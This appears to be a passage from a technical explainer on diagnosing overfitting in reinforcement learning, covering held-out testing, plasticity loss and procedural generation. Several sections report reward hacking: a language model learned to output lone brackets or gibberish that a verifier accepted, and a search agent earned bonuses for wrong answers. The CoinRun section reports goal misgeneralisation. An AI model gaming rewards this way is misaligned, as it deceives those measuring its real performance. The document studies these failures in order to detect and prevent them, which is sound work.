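| Guess "shirt" with probability 0.8 each time | 2.0 |
| Guess "shirt" with probability 2/3 each time | 1.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 1.2 |

The agent has learned the answers for the training pictures, so always repeating its first guess scores as well as working through the alternatives. The training reward therefore doesn't favor working through the alternatives, even though that strategy is better on new pictures.

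In Procgen's Maze game, a PPO agent trained on only 50 levels got steadily worse on unseen levels and ended up doing worse than the random policy it had started from. This is plausibly because random movement sometimes finds the exit, while a policy that strongly favors a wrong move can keep repeating it.

Ghosh and colleagues avoided this decline with LEEP, a method that trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises differences between them. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. This supports their argument, though combining policies may also help for other reasons, since a group of policies without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, by a smaller margin.

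Simply adding randomness doesn't fix overfitting in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. Training on more scenarios reduces overfitting. Once the robot reads more than 95% of new maps correctly, reading the map is the better strategy in new zoos too.

### Early overfitting that later data doesn't repair

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may not recover from overfitting to its first experiences, even when better data arrives. They call this problem primacy bias.

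In one experiment, researchers used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with a replay buffer, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. They collected 100 data points, updated the networks 100,000 times on those points alone and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points. Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, but the experiment shows that early overfitting can do lasting harm.

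In the second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the agent was failing because it had collected bad data. They trained SAC with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly, and then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the old agent had collected useful data but could no longer learn from it.

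As a remedy, they proposed resetting some or all of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tried this on SAC, SPR, which plays Atari games, and DrQ, which controls simulated robots from camera images. The table gives the average score of the middle half of the runs, with the best settings they found for each method.

| Algorithm | Without resets | With resets |
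|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when the algorithm reused its data heavily, and they more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. They brought no major benefit on tasks where the original agent already learned well, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Each reset also causes a sudden but harmless drop in reward, which the agent usually recovers from quickly by relearning from the buffer.

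Each of these tests used the same task for training and evaluation. They show that early experience can stop an agent from mastering the task it trains on, but they don't measure how well it handles new scenarios.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. According to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026), Hussing and colleagues blame value estimates that grow out of control early in training, when the agent has tried few actions. Bordne and Biedenkapp saw this happen when they trained SAC on the same four-legged running task with heavy noise in the observations. But the estimates stayed under control on a humanoid walking task with the same level of noise, so runaway estimates can't explain every failure.

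Resets can't show whether overfitting or runaway value estimates caused the failure, because they remove both. Nikishin and colleagues themselves found runs in which a reset fixed runaway value estimates. Their experiments show that the problem was in the network and that its data was usable, but overfitting may be only part of that problem.

### Damage that appears only in new scenarios

Early training can also leave a fault that doesn't show up in the training reward. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, began with an image-classification task, where they could control the data exactly. In reinforcement learning the data changes as the policy improves, and they imitated this in three ways during the first 1,000 passes through the data. They started with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the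 rest, started with wrong labels and gradually corrected them, or used labels with random errors that became rarer. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct dataset.

By the end, accuracy on the training images was almost the same as if the data had been correct throughout, but accuracy on the test images was clearly lower in all three cases, even after the long final phase.

They propose that networks reuse old features that are good enough. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on correct data, and measured how useful the early features were for the correct task. Early features that supported about 30% accuracy did little harm because the network replaced them, but those that supported about 60% markedly lowered final test accuracy. For the car, a feature that recognises the first ten junctions would be most harmful if it also worked fairly well at many others.

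Igl and colleagues developed a remedy called iterated relearning, or ITER. At intervals, a new network with random weights learns to copy the old network's outputs on current training data, while also learning from reward. It then replaces the old network, and ordinary training continues. The new network learns the same behaviour without going through the whole history of changing data. Nikishin's resets rely on a replay buffer to rebuild the agent's skill, but ITER also works with PPO, which has no such buffer, because the new network learns from the old one.

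In tests with agents trained on 500 levels each of six Procgen games, ITER raised PPO's average score on unseen levels. In Climber it improved the test score but not the training score, which is what we'd expect if it repaired a fault that affected only new levels. In BigFish it improved both scores.

### Loss of plasticity and PPO collapse

Recent work often describes lasting damage as a loss of plasticity, meaning that the network has become less able to learn. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less than it would improve a freshly initialised network. Other researchers use the word for a network's ability to generalise, so its meaning varies between papers. A network can lose one ability and keep the other, as in Igl's experiments, where the networks generalised worse but could still fit the training data well.

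Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity during training with a small test. They added random offsets to the network's current outputs, trained it for a fixed number of steps to match the altered outputs, and calculated

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A score of 1 means the network learned the new outputs completely, and 0 means it made no progress. In the hardest settings tested, networks lost the most ability to learn very early in training. An agent can therefore lose much of its ability to learn while its reward is still rising.

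An agent that has lost plasticity can't learn anything new, but it may keep the skill it has, so its reward levels off rather than falls. In some PPO runs, though, reward collapses as well. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace one kind of collapse to a setting that controls exploration.

When PPO controls a robot, the network usually outputs a mean action μ, and the algorithm draws the actual action a from a normal distribution around it with standard deviation σ. As training proceeds, σ tends to shrink and the robot explores less. The update depends on the gradient of the action's log-probability, which is

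(a − μ)/σ² × (the gradient of μ)

Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the expression is roughly proportional to 1/σ. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient becomes about ten times larger. Grieco and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form under some technical conditions. They also show that the curvature of the objective grows roughly as 1/σ², so in this example it becomes about a hundred times larger. An update size that was safe early in training can then overshoot badly.

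One test of this used Slippery Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on ground whose friction changes every two million steps. Standard PPO's reward collapsed after about four million steps, as σ shrank. Other methods coped with the same changes, so changing friction alone can't explain the collapse.

Two further experiments separated the causes. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse but didn't restore the agent's ability to adapt, and reward stayed at a little over 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. The researchers then made standard PPO follow the values of σ from a run that used a penalty on large weights and a retuned optimiser. PPO's results became comparable to that run's. Because the researchers changed σ directly, this is good evidence that σ was a cause and not just a symptom, at least for this kind of policy on this task.

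*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in a simulated drone that learned to hover in wind. The standard PPO policy broke down after ten million steps, while a version with a penalty on large weights kept working. The paper attributes the breakdown to an increase in dormant units, neurons that have largely stopped responding. The failing network did show this increase, but that alone doesn't show that dormant units caused the failure.

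Many plasticity experiments change the task abruptly, as Slippery Ant does. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less loss of plasticity when the change was gradual. Results from sudden changes may therefore exaggerate the risk in runs where the scenarios change slowly.

### Telling memorisation, lost plasticity and forgetting apart

A policy forgets when it loses a skill, often because new updates overwrite it. Some forgetting is normal. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) measured it across several kinds of deep learning, including a DQN agent that balanced a pole, and found that a moderate amount made learning more efficient. Forgetting becomes a problem when the policy still needs the lost skill.

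These faults have different effects on the training curve, and a few comparisons can tell them apart. The table also includes unstable updates because they can lower reward even on familiar scenarios.

| Fault | Effect on training reward | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised scenarios | Stays high while the scenario mix is unchanged | The same policy scores much lower on held-out scenarios of similar difficulty |
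| Lost plasticity | Usually levels off, but can fall if the task changes and the policy can't adapt | A fresh network learns more from the same data |
| Forgetting | Falls if the forgotten scenarios are still in the average | An earlier checkpoint does better on those scenarios, and a little practice restores the skill |
| Unstable updates | Falls, often suddenly | Gradients or value estimates grow sharply before the fall, and smaller updates prevent it |

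Suppose the car's reward on its ten initial junctions falls from 0.90 to 0.60 after engineers add new ones. Memorisation alone can't explain the drop. If a little practice on the initial junctions brings the score back to 0.90, the car had probably forgotten them. If practice hardly helps but a fresh network learns the same junctions easily, the old network has lost plasticity.

Comparing the trained network with a fresh one is simple for algorithms with a replay buffer, because both can learn from the same stored data. With PPO, a fresh network has to collect its own episodes, so a fair comparison gives both networks the same scenarios and the same number of new episodes.

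## How held-out scenarios reveal overfitting, and what they miss

A policy that has memorised its training scenarios can earn the same reward on them as a policy that has learned the task. Running both on held-out scenarios usually tells them apart. This works less well when the reward is faulty, or when the held-out scenarios share a quirk with the training scenarios.

### How to take the measurement

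Before training starts, researchers set aside held-out scenarios from the same source as the training scenarios. If training will reuse a fixed pool, they also choose a fixed subset of it, such as 200 junctions out of 1,000. They then repeat three steps throughout the run:

1. Save a checkpoint and freeze it, so that it can't learn from the test.
2. Run it on the training subset and on the held-out scenarios under identical settings, including the method of choosing actions.
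3. Average the two sets separately, and plot both averages against the amount of training.

The logged training reward is a poor substitute for a test score on the training subset, because it includes the effects of exploration. Suppose the simulated car randomly varies its actions during training but always takes its top-ranked action in tests. It crosses its practice junctions 80% of the time in training and 88% in tests, and it crosses held-out junctions 78% of the time in tests. Using the logged reward gives a gap of 2 points, but the gap under test conditions is 10. The training and held-out scores are also estimates, so a small difference between two checkpoints may be due to chance.

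Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured test performance throughout training, so they had a test curve alongside every training curve. Many copies of their agent played at once and sent updates to a shared network. One extra copy, the test worker, kept fetching the latest weights and played only test levels, but never sent an update back.

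### Perfect training reward, very different test reward

In their experiments, the agent moved around a grid maze, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The highest possible total was 2.1 in every maze, and the agent lost a point if it ran out of time. The table shows final rewards in the simplest type of maze for two kinds of neural network. Each figure is an average over the three agents with the best training reward.

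| Training levels | Training reward, both networks | Test reward, convolutional network | Test reward, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

All these agents had the highest possible training reward, yet some played new mazes almost perfectly and others failed. Performance on new mazes depended on the type of network as well as the number of training levels. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so what it learns about an object in one corner also applies elsewhere. That suits these mazes, where an object is worth the same wherever it is.

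Test reward mostly stayed level when training continued for a long time. But a few agents with small training sets got worse on the test levels, so longer training sometimes caused overfitting.

Researchers have often tried to guard against overfitting without a test set by adding randomness to the environment. One method starts the agent in a random place. Another, called sticky actions, sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. These methods expose programs that replay a memorised list of moves, such as Brute, which once beat the best learning algorithms on 45 of 55 Atari games.

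Random starts and sticky actions did not reliably expose the overfitted maze agents. When Zhang and colleagues added either or both to the training mazes, agents that did badly in new mazes still scored highly in the training ones. A sticky action pushes the agent only slightly off its path, and the network can recover in a maze it knows.

Adding the same randomness during training helped test scores a little but didn't prevent memorisation. To test for memorisation, the researchers randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward and kept the result fixed for that maze. With a flip probability of one half, nothing learned in one maze helps in another. The agents still reached nearly the highest possible reward on small sets of these mazes, even with random starts and sticky actions.

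Starting the car a metre from its usual position at a familiar junction tests whether it can cope with a small disturbance. The misleading billboard is still there, so the test can't show whether the car depends on it.

### Skill that ends with the first few levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment that comes close to showing an agent that has learned only its first scenarios. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each of the 16 Procgen games. Every episode began at the first level, continued to the next level each time the agent completed one, and ended at any failure.

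This arrangement gives agents far more practice on the first levels than on later ones. An agent that passes each level 90% of the time would reach the eleventh level in about 35% of episodes and the twenty-first in about 12%. The actual agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game.

The agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. In most games they became competent at the first several, so training reward rose as if they were learning to play. But their test scores on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

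This is an extreme case because the agents saw only about 20 levels, always in the same order, but it shows that overfitting to the first scenarios can produce a high training score.

### Reading the two curves together

The next table shows the logged training reward, which most people have, alongside the score on a fixed set of held-out scenarios.

| Training reward | Held-out score | Likely causes | Next check |
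|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The policy is learning something that works beyond its training scenarios | Test it on harder or deliberately altered scenarios |
| Rises | Falls | Overfitting to the training scenarios, or a faulty reward | Score the true goal on the training scenarios |
| Falls | Rises | A harder scenario mix, stricter rules or a biased log; sometimes the policy has given up tricks that worked only in the pool | Run the earlier and later checkpoints on the fixed training subset |
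| Falls | Falls | Unstable updates, forgetting or lost plasticity | Look for sudden growth in gradients or value estimates, and see whether a little practice restores the lost skill |

The car whose training moved from ten junctions to a junction generator belongs in the third row. Its logged reward fell mainly because the new mix of junctions was harder, while its reward on unseen junctions rose.

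A flat training curve can be hard to interpret without another measurement, particularly in RLVR. Many RLVR algorithms generate a group of responses to each prompt and learn from the differences in their rewards, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its responses earn the same reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about small-scale training runs, recommends logging the share of such groups. If that share is high and the held-out score is also flat, learning has probably stalled, and Verma advises changing the data, the reward or the grouping. If the share is low, the model may still be learning, so Verma advises waiting.

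### Telling a faulty reward from overfitting

Reward hacking can produce the same curves as overfitting, with training reward rising while held-out accuracy falls. It happens when a policy exploits a faulty reward, one that reinforces something other than what the researchers want.

MetaDrive's driving reward could let a policy's average reward rise while its success rate falls on the same junctions, because it counts distance driven as well as arrival. The policy could drive further along the long routes before crashing, while completing fewer of the short ones. This differs from overfitting, where the policy does succeed on the junctions it trained on.

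Scoring the true goal on the training scenarios separates the two problems:

| Problem | Training reward | True goal, training scenarios | True goal, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to scenarios | High | High | Low |
| Faulty reward | High | Low | Low |

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran this test on a 7-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics problems. The reward came from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Verifiers made of fixed rules almost never accepted wrong answers, but across several datasets they rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because of how the answers were formatted. The researchers therefore added a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected.

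They tried an off-the-shelf model for this job, then a version they had trained to check answers. The trained version did better in advance tests. Among answers the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, compared with the off-the-shelf model's 49%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct.

During reinforcement learning, training reward surged after about 450 iterations. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 training prompts, generated responses and had GPT-4o, a larger language model, judge them. GPT-4o's scores didn't rise with the training reward, and they dropped steeply towards the end of the run. The model being trained had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or a long stretch of gibberish, both of which the verifier accepted.

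These were training prompts, so unfamiliar problems can't explain the low scores GPT-4o gave. A model that had merely memorised the answers would have scored well. GPT-4o was also a reasonable judge, since its verdicts agreed closely with human annotators' on 1,000 examples. Its scores played no part in the reward, so training didn't favour answers that GPT-4o would wrongly score highly.

A verifier can be exploitable even when training reward closely agrees with an independent judge. Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained with the off-the-shelf verifier, but it accepted 23.6% of the empty answers, such as single symbols, that they tested it on. They suspect that the model they trained wasn't strong enough to find this weakness.

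A verifier can also make training reward too low. The verifier's rules missed more correct answers when the answers came from a stronger model. A training curve may therefore level off partly because the verifier does not detect the improvement.

Verma describes a longer run, with a language model that answered questions by using a search tool. The reward added five parts:

reward = correctness + grounding bonus − search cost − repetition penalty − invalid-action penalty

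with a weight on each of the last four. Correctness, from 0 to 1, measured how well the answer matched the known one, and the grounding bonus rewarded answers that used the retrieved text. The model could collect that bonus and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

The detailed timeline is more complicated than the account in the book's introduction, which describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8% at step 500, when the run still seemed healthy. By step 1,000 it was about 19.9%, while the training score had reached about 0.50. At step 1,302 the training score collapsed too, as responses grew long enough to hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the score collapsed again at step 1,416.

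The fall in held-out accuracy would fit either overfitting or a faulty reward. Better evidence for a faulty reward came from changing the formula. If f is the correctness score and B is the total of the other four parts, the new reward was

reward = f + f · σ(f) · B

where σ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 at f = 0 and about 0.73 at f = 1. Suppose good search habits are worth B = 0.4. Under the old formula a completely wrong answer could still earn 0.4, but under the new one it earns nothing. A fully correct answer earns 1.4 under the old formula and about 1.29 under the new one. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped after this change. That points to the reward as the main cause, though overfitting may have contributed to the decline.

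### How different the held-out scenarios are

A good held-out score shows only that the policy works on scenarios like the ones in that set. The easiest test uses new scenarios from the same generator that produced the training ones. A harder test changes the settings, for example by adding traffic to the car's junctions. The hardest moves the policy to a different environment, such as a motorway.

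Even a small change to a scenario can expose overfitting. In *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Azad, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a football simulator and then changed the players' starting positions. In the Pass and Shoot exercise, two attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper on one side of the pitch, and the test mirrored this setup on the other side. The agents averaged a goal difference of about 0.6 in training, out of a maximum of 1, but failed to generalise to the mirrored version.

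The drop was generally smaller in defensive exercises. The researchers suggest this was because the training scenarios for defence had more varied starting positions. That is plausible, but attacking and defending differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

Testing specific scenarios can also reveal weaknesses that a good average hides. Azad and colleagues took a ready-made agent that won full matches by an average of 6.99 goals and placed it in a situation with two unmarked teammates near the opponent's goal, where its average goal difference was only 0.1. After they trained it further on the mirror image of that situation, its average goal difference on the original rose to 0.67. In this case, training on one side of the pitch did carry over to the other, perhaps because the agent had already played full matches.

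Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, compared how well models generalize to harder tasks and to different environments. They trained language models in five text-based environments and split each environment's tasks into easy and hard. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model trained only on easy tasks for the two middle columns and on all of an environment's tasks for the last column.

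| Training environment | Easy test tasks | Hard test tasks | Average over the other four environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +44.0 | +60.1 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +6.2 | +10.7 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +51.3 | +31.4 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | +55.0 | +68.3 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | +15.1 | +28.2 | −3.2 |

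Training on easy tasks helped a lot with hard ones in the same environment. The gains were often larger on hard tasks than on easy ones, partly because the model's lower starting score left more room to improve. The same 7-billion-parameter model's scores also determined which tasks counted as hard, so it may have done badly on some of them by chance and scored higher on a later attempt. This can't account for most of the effect, because a smaller model, whose scores weren't used to sort the tasks, gained 64.7 points on the hard WebShop tasks.

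Gains in unfamiliar environments were much smaller, averaging 3.44 points for the larger model and 3.32 for the smaller one, but results varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, probably because both environments require good search queries. Training on BabyAI lowered the same starting score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded from the model's failures that it had come to rely on the list.

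Held-out BabyAI tasks couldn't have revealed this dependence, because they come with the list too. On those tasks, the model's score rose from 67.00 to 88.79.

### What a generator never varies

CoinRun has the same limitation in a simpler form. Cobbe and colleagues designed the game so that the agent starts at the far left of every level, the coin lies at the far right, and only collecting the coin earns a reward. Going to the far right therefore works as well as looking for the coin.

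In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck instead.

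Adding more held-out levels from the original generator wouldn't help. Let policy A go for the coin and policy B go for the right-hand end, and suppose they are equally good at avoiding obstacles. Then

J_c(A) = J_c(B) for every level c that the generator can produce

so their averages are equal too, whether the test uses a hundred levels or a million. Both policies can have a generalisation gap of zero.

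Moving the coin separates seeking the coin from moving right, but the success rate still needs a baseline, because an agent can run into a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a company's paper about its own remedy, reports that an ordinary agent trained on 100,000 levels collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and obstacles. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

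Slightly varying the coin's position during training helped agents learn to collect it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

In a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. They still relied on location when Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner, and stopped only when that area became quite large.

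Sometimes the training scenarios don't determine what the right behaviour is. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never shown whether colour or shape mattered, so someone has to decide which object is correct before choosing the gem can count as a failure.

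A useful precaution for the car is to list the features that never vary in the junction generator, or that always vary together, and build test junctions that break those patterns. If every training route goes straight ahead, a car that ignores its route instructions can still pass every held-out test from that generator. A few junctions with left turns would reveal the problem.

### A guarantee without a test set

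Mathematical bounds are another way to rule out memorisation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to calculate a minimum for a model's average success on new prompts. The calculation uses only the training prompts and how much training changed the model's weights.

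A small change to a model can't store many answers. If a change that fits into 2,000 bits makes a model succeed on most of 450,000 problems, the change must contain something more general than a list of answers.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

Here Ĵ(π) is the average success on m training prompts with n responses to each, and C is the size of the compressed change in bits. With m = 450,000, n = 64, C = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is about 0.044. A model with 80% success in training would therefore have at least about 75.6% success on new prompts, with 95% confidence. If the change were a million bits, the amount subtracted would be about 0.99, and the bound would be useless.

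Ordinary training changes too many weights for this to work. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a model normally, then taught a second copy to imitate it through a tiny, heavily compressed change to the weights. The copy kept 84–97% of the first model's performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was 6–11% below the copy's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the model's accuracy before training.

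The guarantee covers the compressed copy but not the model it imitated. It also requires the training prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, so it can't rule out a problem like CoinRun's, which appears only when the distribution changes. It can't rule out a faulty verifier either, because success is measured by that same verifier. The experiments used models with no more than 4 billion parameters.

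A held-out set gives a similar guarantee with much less effort. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 held-out prompts are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most about 3.9 percentage points below the measured rate. This holds for a model of any size, provided nobody used those prompts to train or choose it. Setting aside 1,000 of 450,000 prompts leaves nearly all of them for training, so the PAC-Bayes bound is more useful as proof that RLVR can teach something general than as a way to test checkpoints.

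## How randomised scenario generation changes what is learned

Held-out scenarios can reveal overfitting but can't prevent it. The most direct remedy is to train on more scenarios. Researchers can't design many thousands of junctions or game levels by hand, so they write programs to produce them. Randomised scenario generation, which games researchers usually call procedural generation, draws each scenario's features at random within limits the researchers set.

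### From a random seed to an episode

MetaDrive, the driving simulator introduced earlier, makes roads by joining ready-made pieces called blocks. Li and colleagues describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers choose the parameters and their ranges, such as the number of blocks in a map and how much wheel friction or vehicle size may vary.
2. A random seed fixes all the random choices that follow.
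3. The program picks a block at random and lines up one of its open ends with an open end of the existing road.
4. It checks whether the new block would overlap the road already built. If it would, the program tries another block, up to a set number of tries. If all the tries fail, it removes the previous block and continues from there, and if the whole map fails it starts again.
5. It adds traffic, sometimes obstacles such as traffic cones, and finally the car that is learning to drive.
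6. The episode runs, and the next one begins with another draw.

The check in step 4 guarantees a sensible road, but traffic could still block the route and make the scenario unsolvable. Roads with several sharp bends are more likely to run into themselves, so the program will tend to reject more of them at this step, and the car will encounter them less often than expected from the parameter ranges.

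Another approach is to build scenarios so that they are playable from the start. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) does this for simplified versions of four arcade games. In its version of Zelda, the player has to pick up a key and leave through a door without being killed. The generator first draws a maze in which every open square connects to every other, then removes some walls at random. Removing walls can only add routes, so the player can always reach the key and the door, wherever the generator puts them. The generator places enemies last, far from the player.

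*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* estimates that more than 99% of levels in each Procgen game can be solved, but doesn't guarantee that every level can be.

A few impossible scenarios do little harm, but a larger share wastes training and distorts the reward curve. Suppose a simulated car can't cross 5% of its junctions however well it drives. If engineers then allow heavier traffic and the impossible share rises to 20%, even a perfect driver's success rate falls from 95% to 80%. On the reward curve, this drop would look like an early peak followed by a decline.

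### A fixed pool or a new scenario every time

A generator can supply either a fixed pool of scenarios or fresh ones. For a fixed pool, researchers choose a list of seeds, say 1 to 1,000, and train the agent on those scenarios repeatedly. With fresh sampling, each episode gets a new random seed. The game CoinRun has 2^32 possible seeds, about 4.3 billion, so an agent that plays two million randomly drawn levels will see only a few hundred repeats.

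In the earlier billboard example, each added junction left fewer irrelevant details that predicted the right move by chance. Sampling new junctions throughout training leaves even fewer, because a detail that happens to predict the right move at one set of junctions will probably fail at the next.

An equation from evolutionary biology shows what this does to a bad habit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning. Give each attempt a score s, which is 1 if the attempt shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the score of any given attempt stays fixed, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

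ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance. It is positive when attempts with the trait gain probability on average, and negative when they lose it. Biologists know this as the selection part of the Price equation.

Suppose half of the car's attempts follow the billboard and half follow the traffic. In a pool of scenarios where the billboard is always right, every attempt succeeds, so the covariance between following the billboard and reward is zero. The update therefore leaves the share of attempts that follow the billboard at 0.50.

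Now draw fresh junctions, where the billboard is right half the time. At the junctions where it is right, again nothing changes. At the others, the attempts that follow the traffic succeed and those that follow the billboard fail. If an update makes the successes 1.2 times as likely and the failures 0.8 times as likely, the share of attempts that follow the billboard becomes

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.50 × 0.8) = 0.45

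The covariance is −0.05, so further updates will keep making the habit less likely. New scenarios therefore stop a trick from earning reward and also produce the failures that train the policy to drop it.

Fixed pools still have a use in research. Cobbe and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of levels and testing on new ones is the better way to compare how well methods generalise. With fresh sampling, a method can score higher just because its settings were tuned for faster learning, which needn't help it learn more from a limited number of levels. When the aim is to build an agent for use, however, it is better to train on as many new scenarios as the generator can easily supply.

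### How many levels agents needed

In 2019 Cobbe and colleagues measured how many training levels it took to stop agents overfitting in CoinRun. Their level generator picks one of three difficulty settings with equal probability. The setting influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

The researchers trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million time steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. If its episodes were about as long as the ninth agent's, the agent with 100 levels played each level around 20,000 times.

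They repeated the whole experiment five times with new pools, using two neural networks, a basic one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved at the end of training for some of the pool sizes.

| Training levels | Basic network, training | Basic network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
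| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With both networks, the agent with the highest training score was the one trained on 100 levels, which scored lowest of the nine on new levels. The basic network's training score fell by about ten points as the number of training levels grew to 16,000, while its test score rose by more than 20.

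The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the network and the game. At 4,000 levels, the gap was about two points for the deeper network but still about 12 for the basic one. In another game, the agent moved through mazes between 3 and 25 squares wide and could see only its immediate surroundings. Training on 16,000 mazes still left a gap of about 12 points, which disappeared at 128,000 mazes.

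The same group extended the experiment to all 16 Procgen games, training agents for 200 million steps on pools of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small pools in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The results show that thousands of levels can be too few, but 10,000 isn't necessarily the right target for a new project, because these were small networks trained from scratch several years ago.

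Results in driving are broadly similar. Li and colleagues found that larger and more varied training sets made their simulated car better at unseen scenarios, both on generated roads and on roads and traffic recorded in the real world. But adding randomly generated scenes usually increases both the number and the variety of scenarios, so a result like this doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

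### Why training reward can rise as the pool grows

In most machine learning, a larger training set is harder to fit, so adding data lowers the training score. The basic network in CoinRun mostly followed that pattern. Cobbe and colleagues found a different pattern in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant in which the agent explores a large level to find several coins while avoiding monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The table shows average scores after two billion steps.

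| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels increases, the training score first falls, then climbs above where it started. This is probably because the agent shifts from memorising levels to learning skills that work across them. An agent can memorise 100 levels, but it can't memorise 1,600 as thoroughly in the same time, and 1,600 are still too few for it to learn to play well in general. With hundreds of thousands, what it learns in one level helps in the others, so it no longer needs to memorise them.

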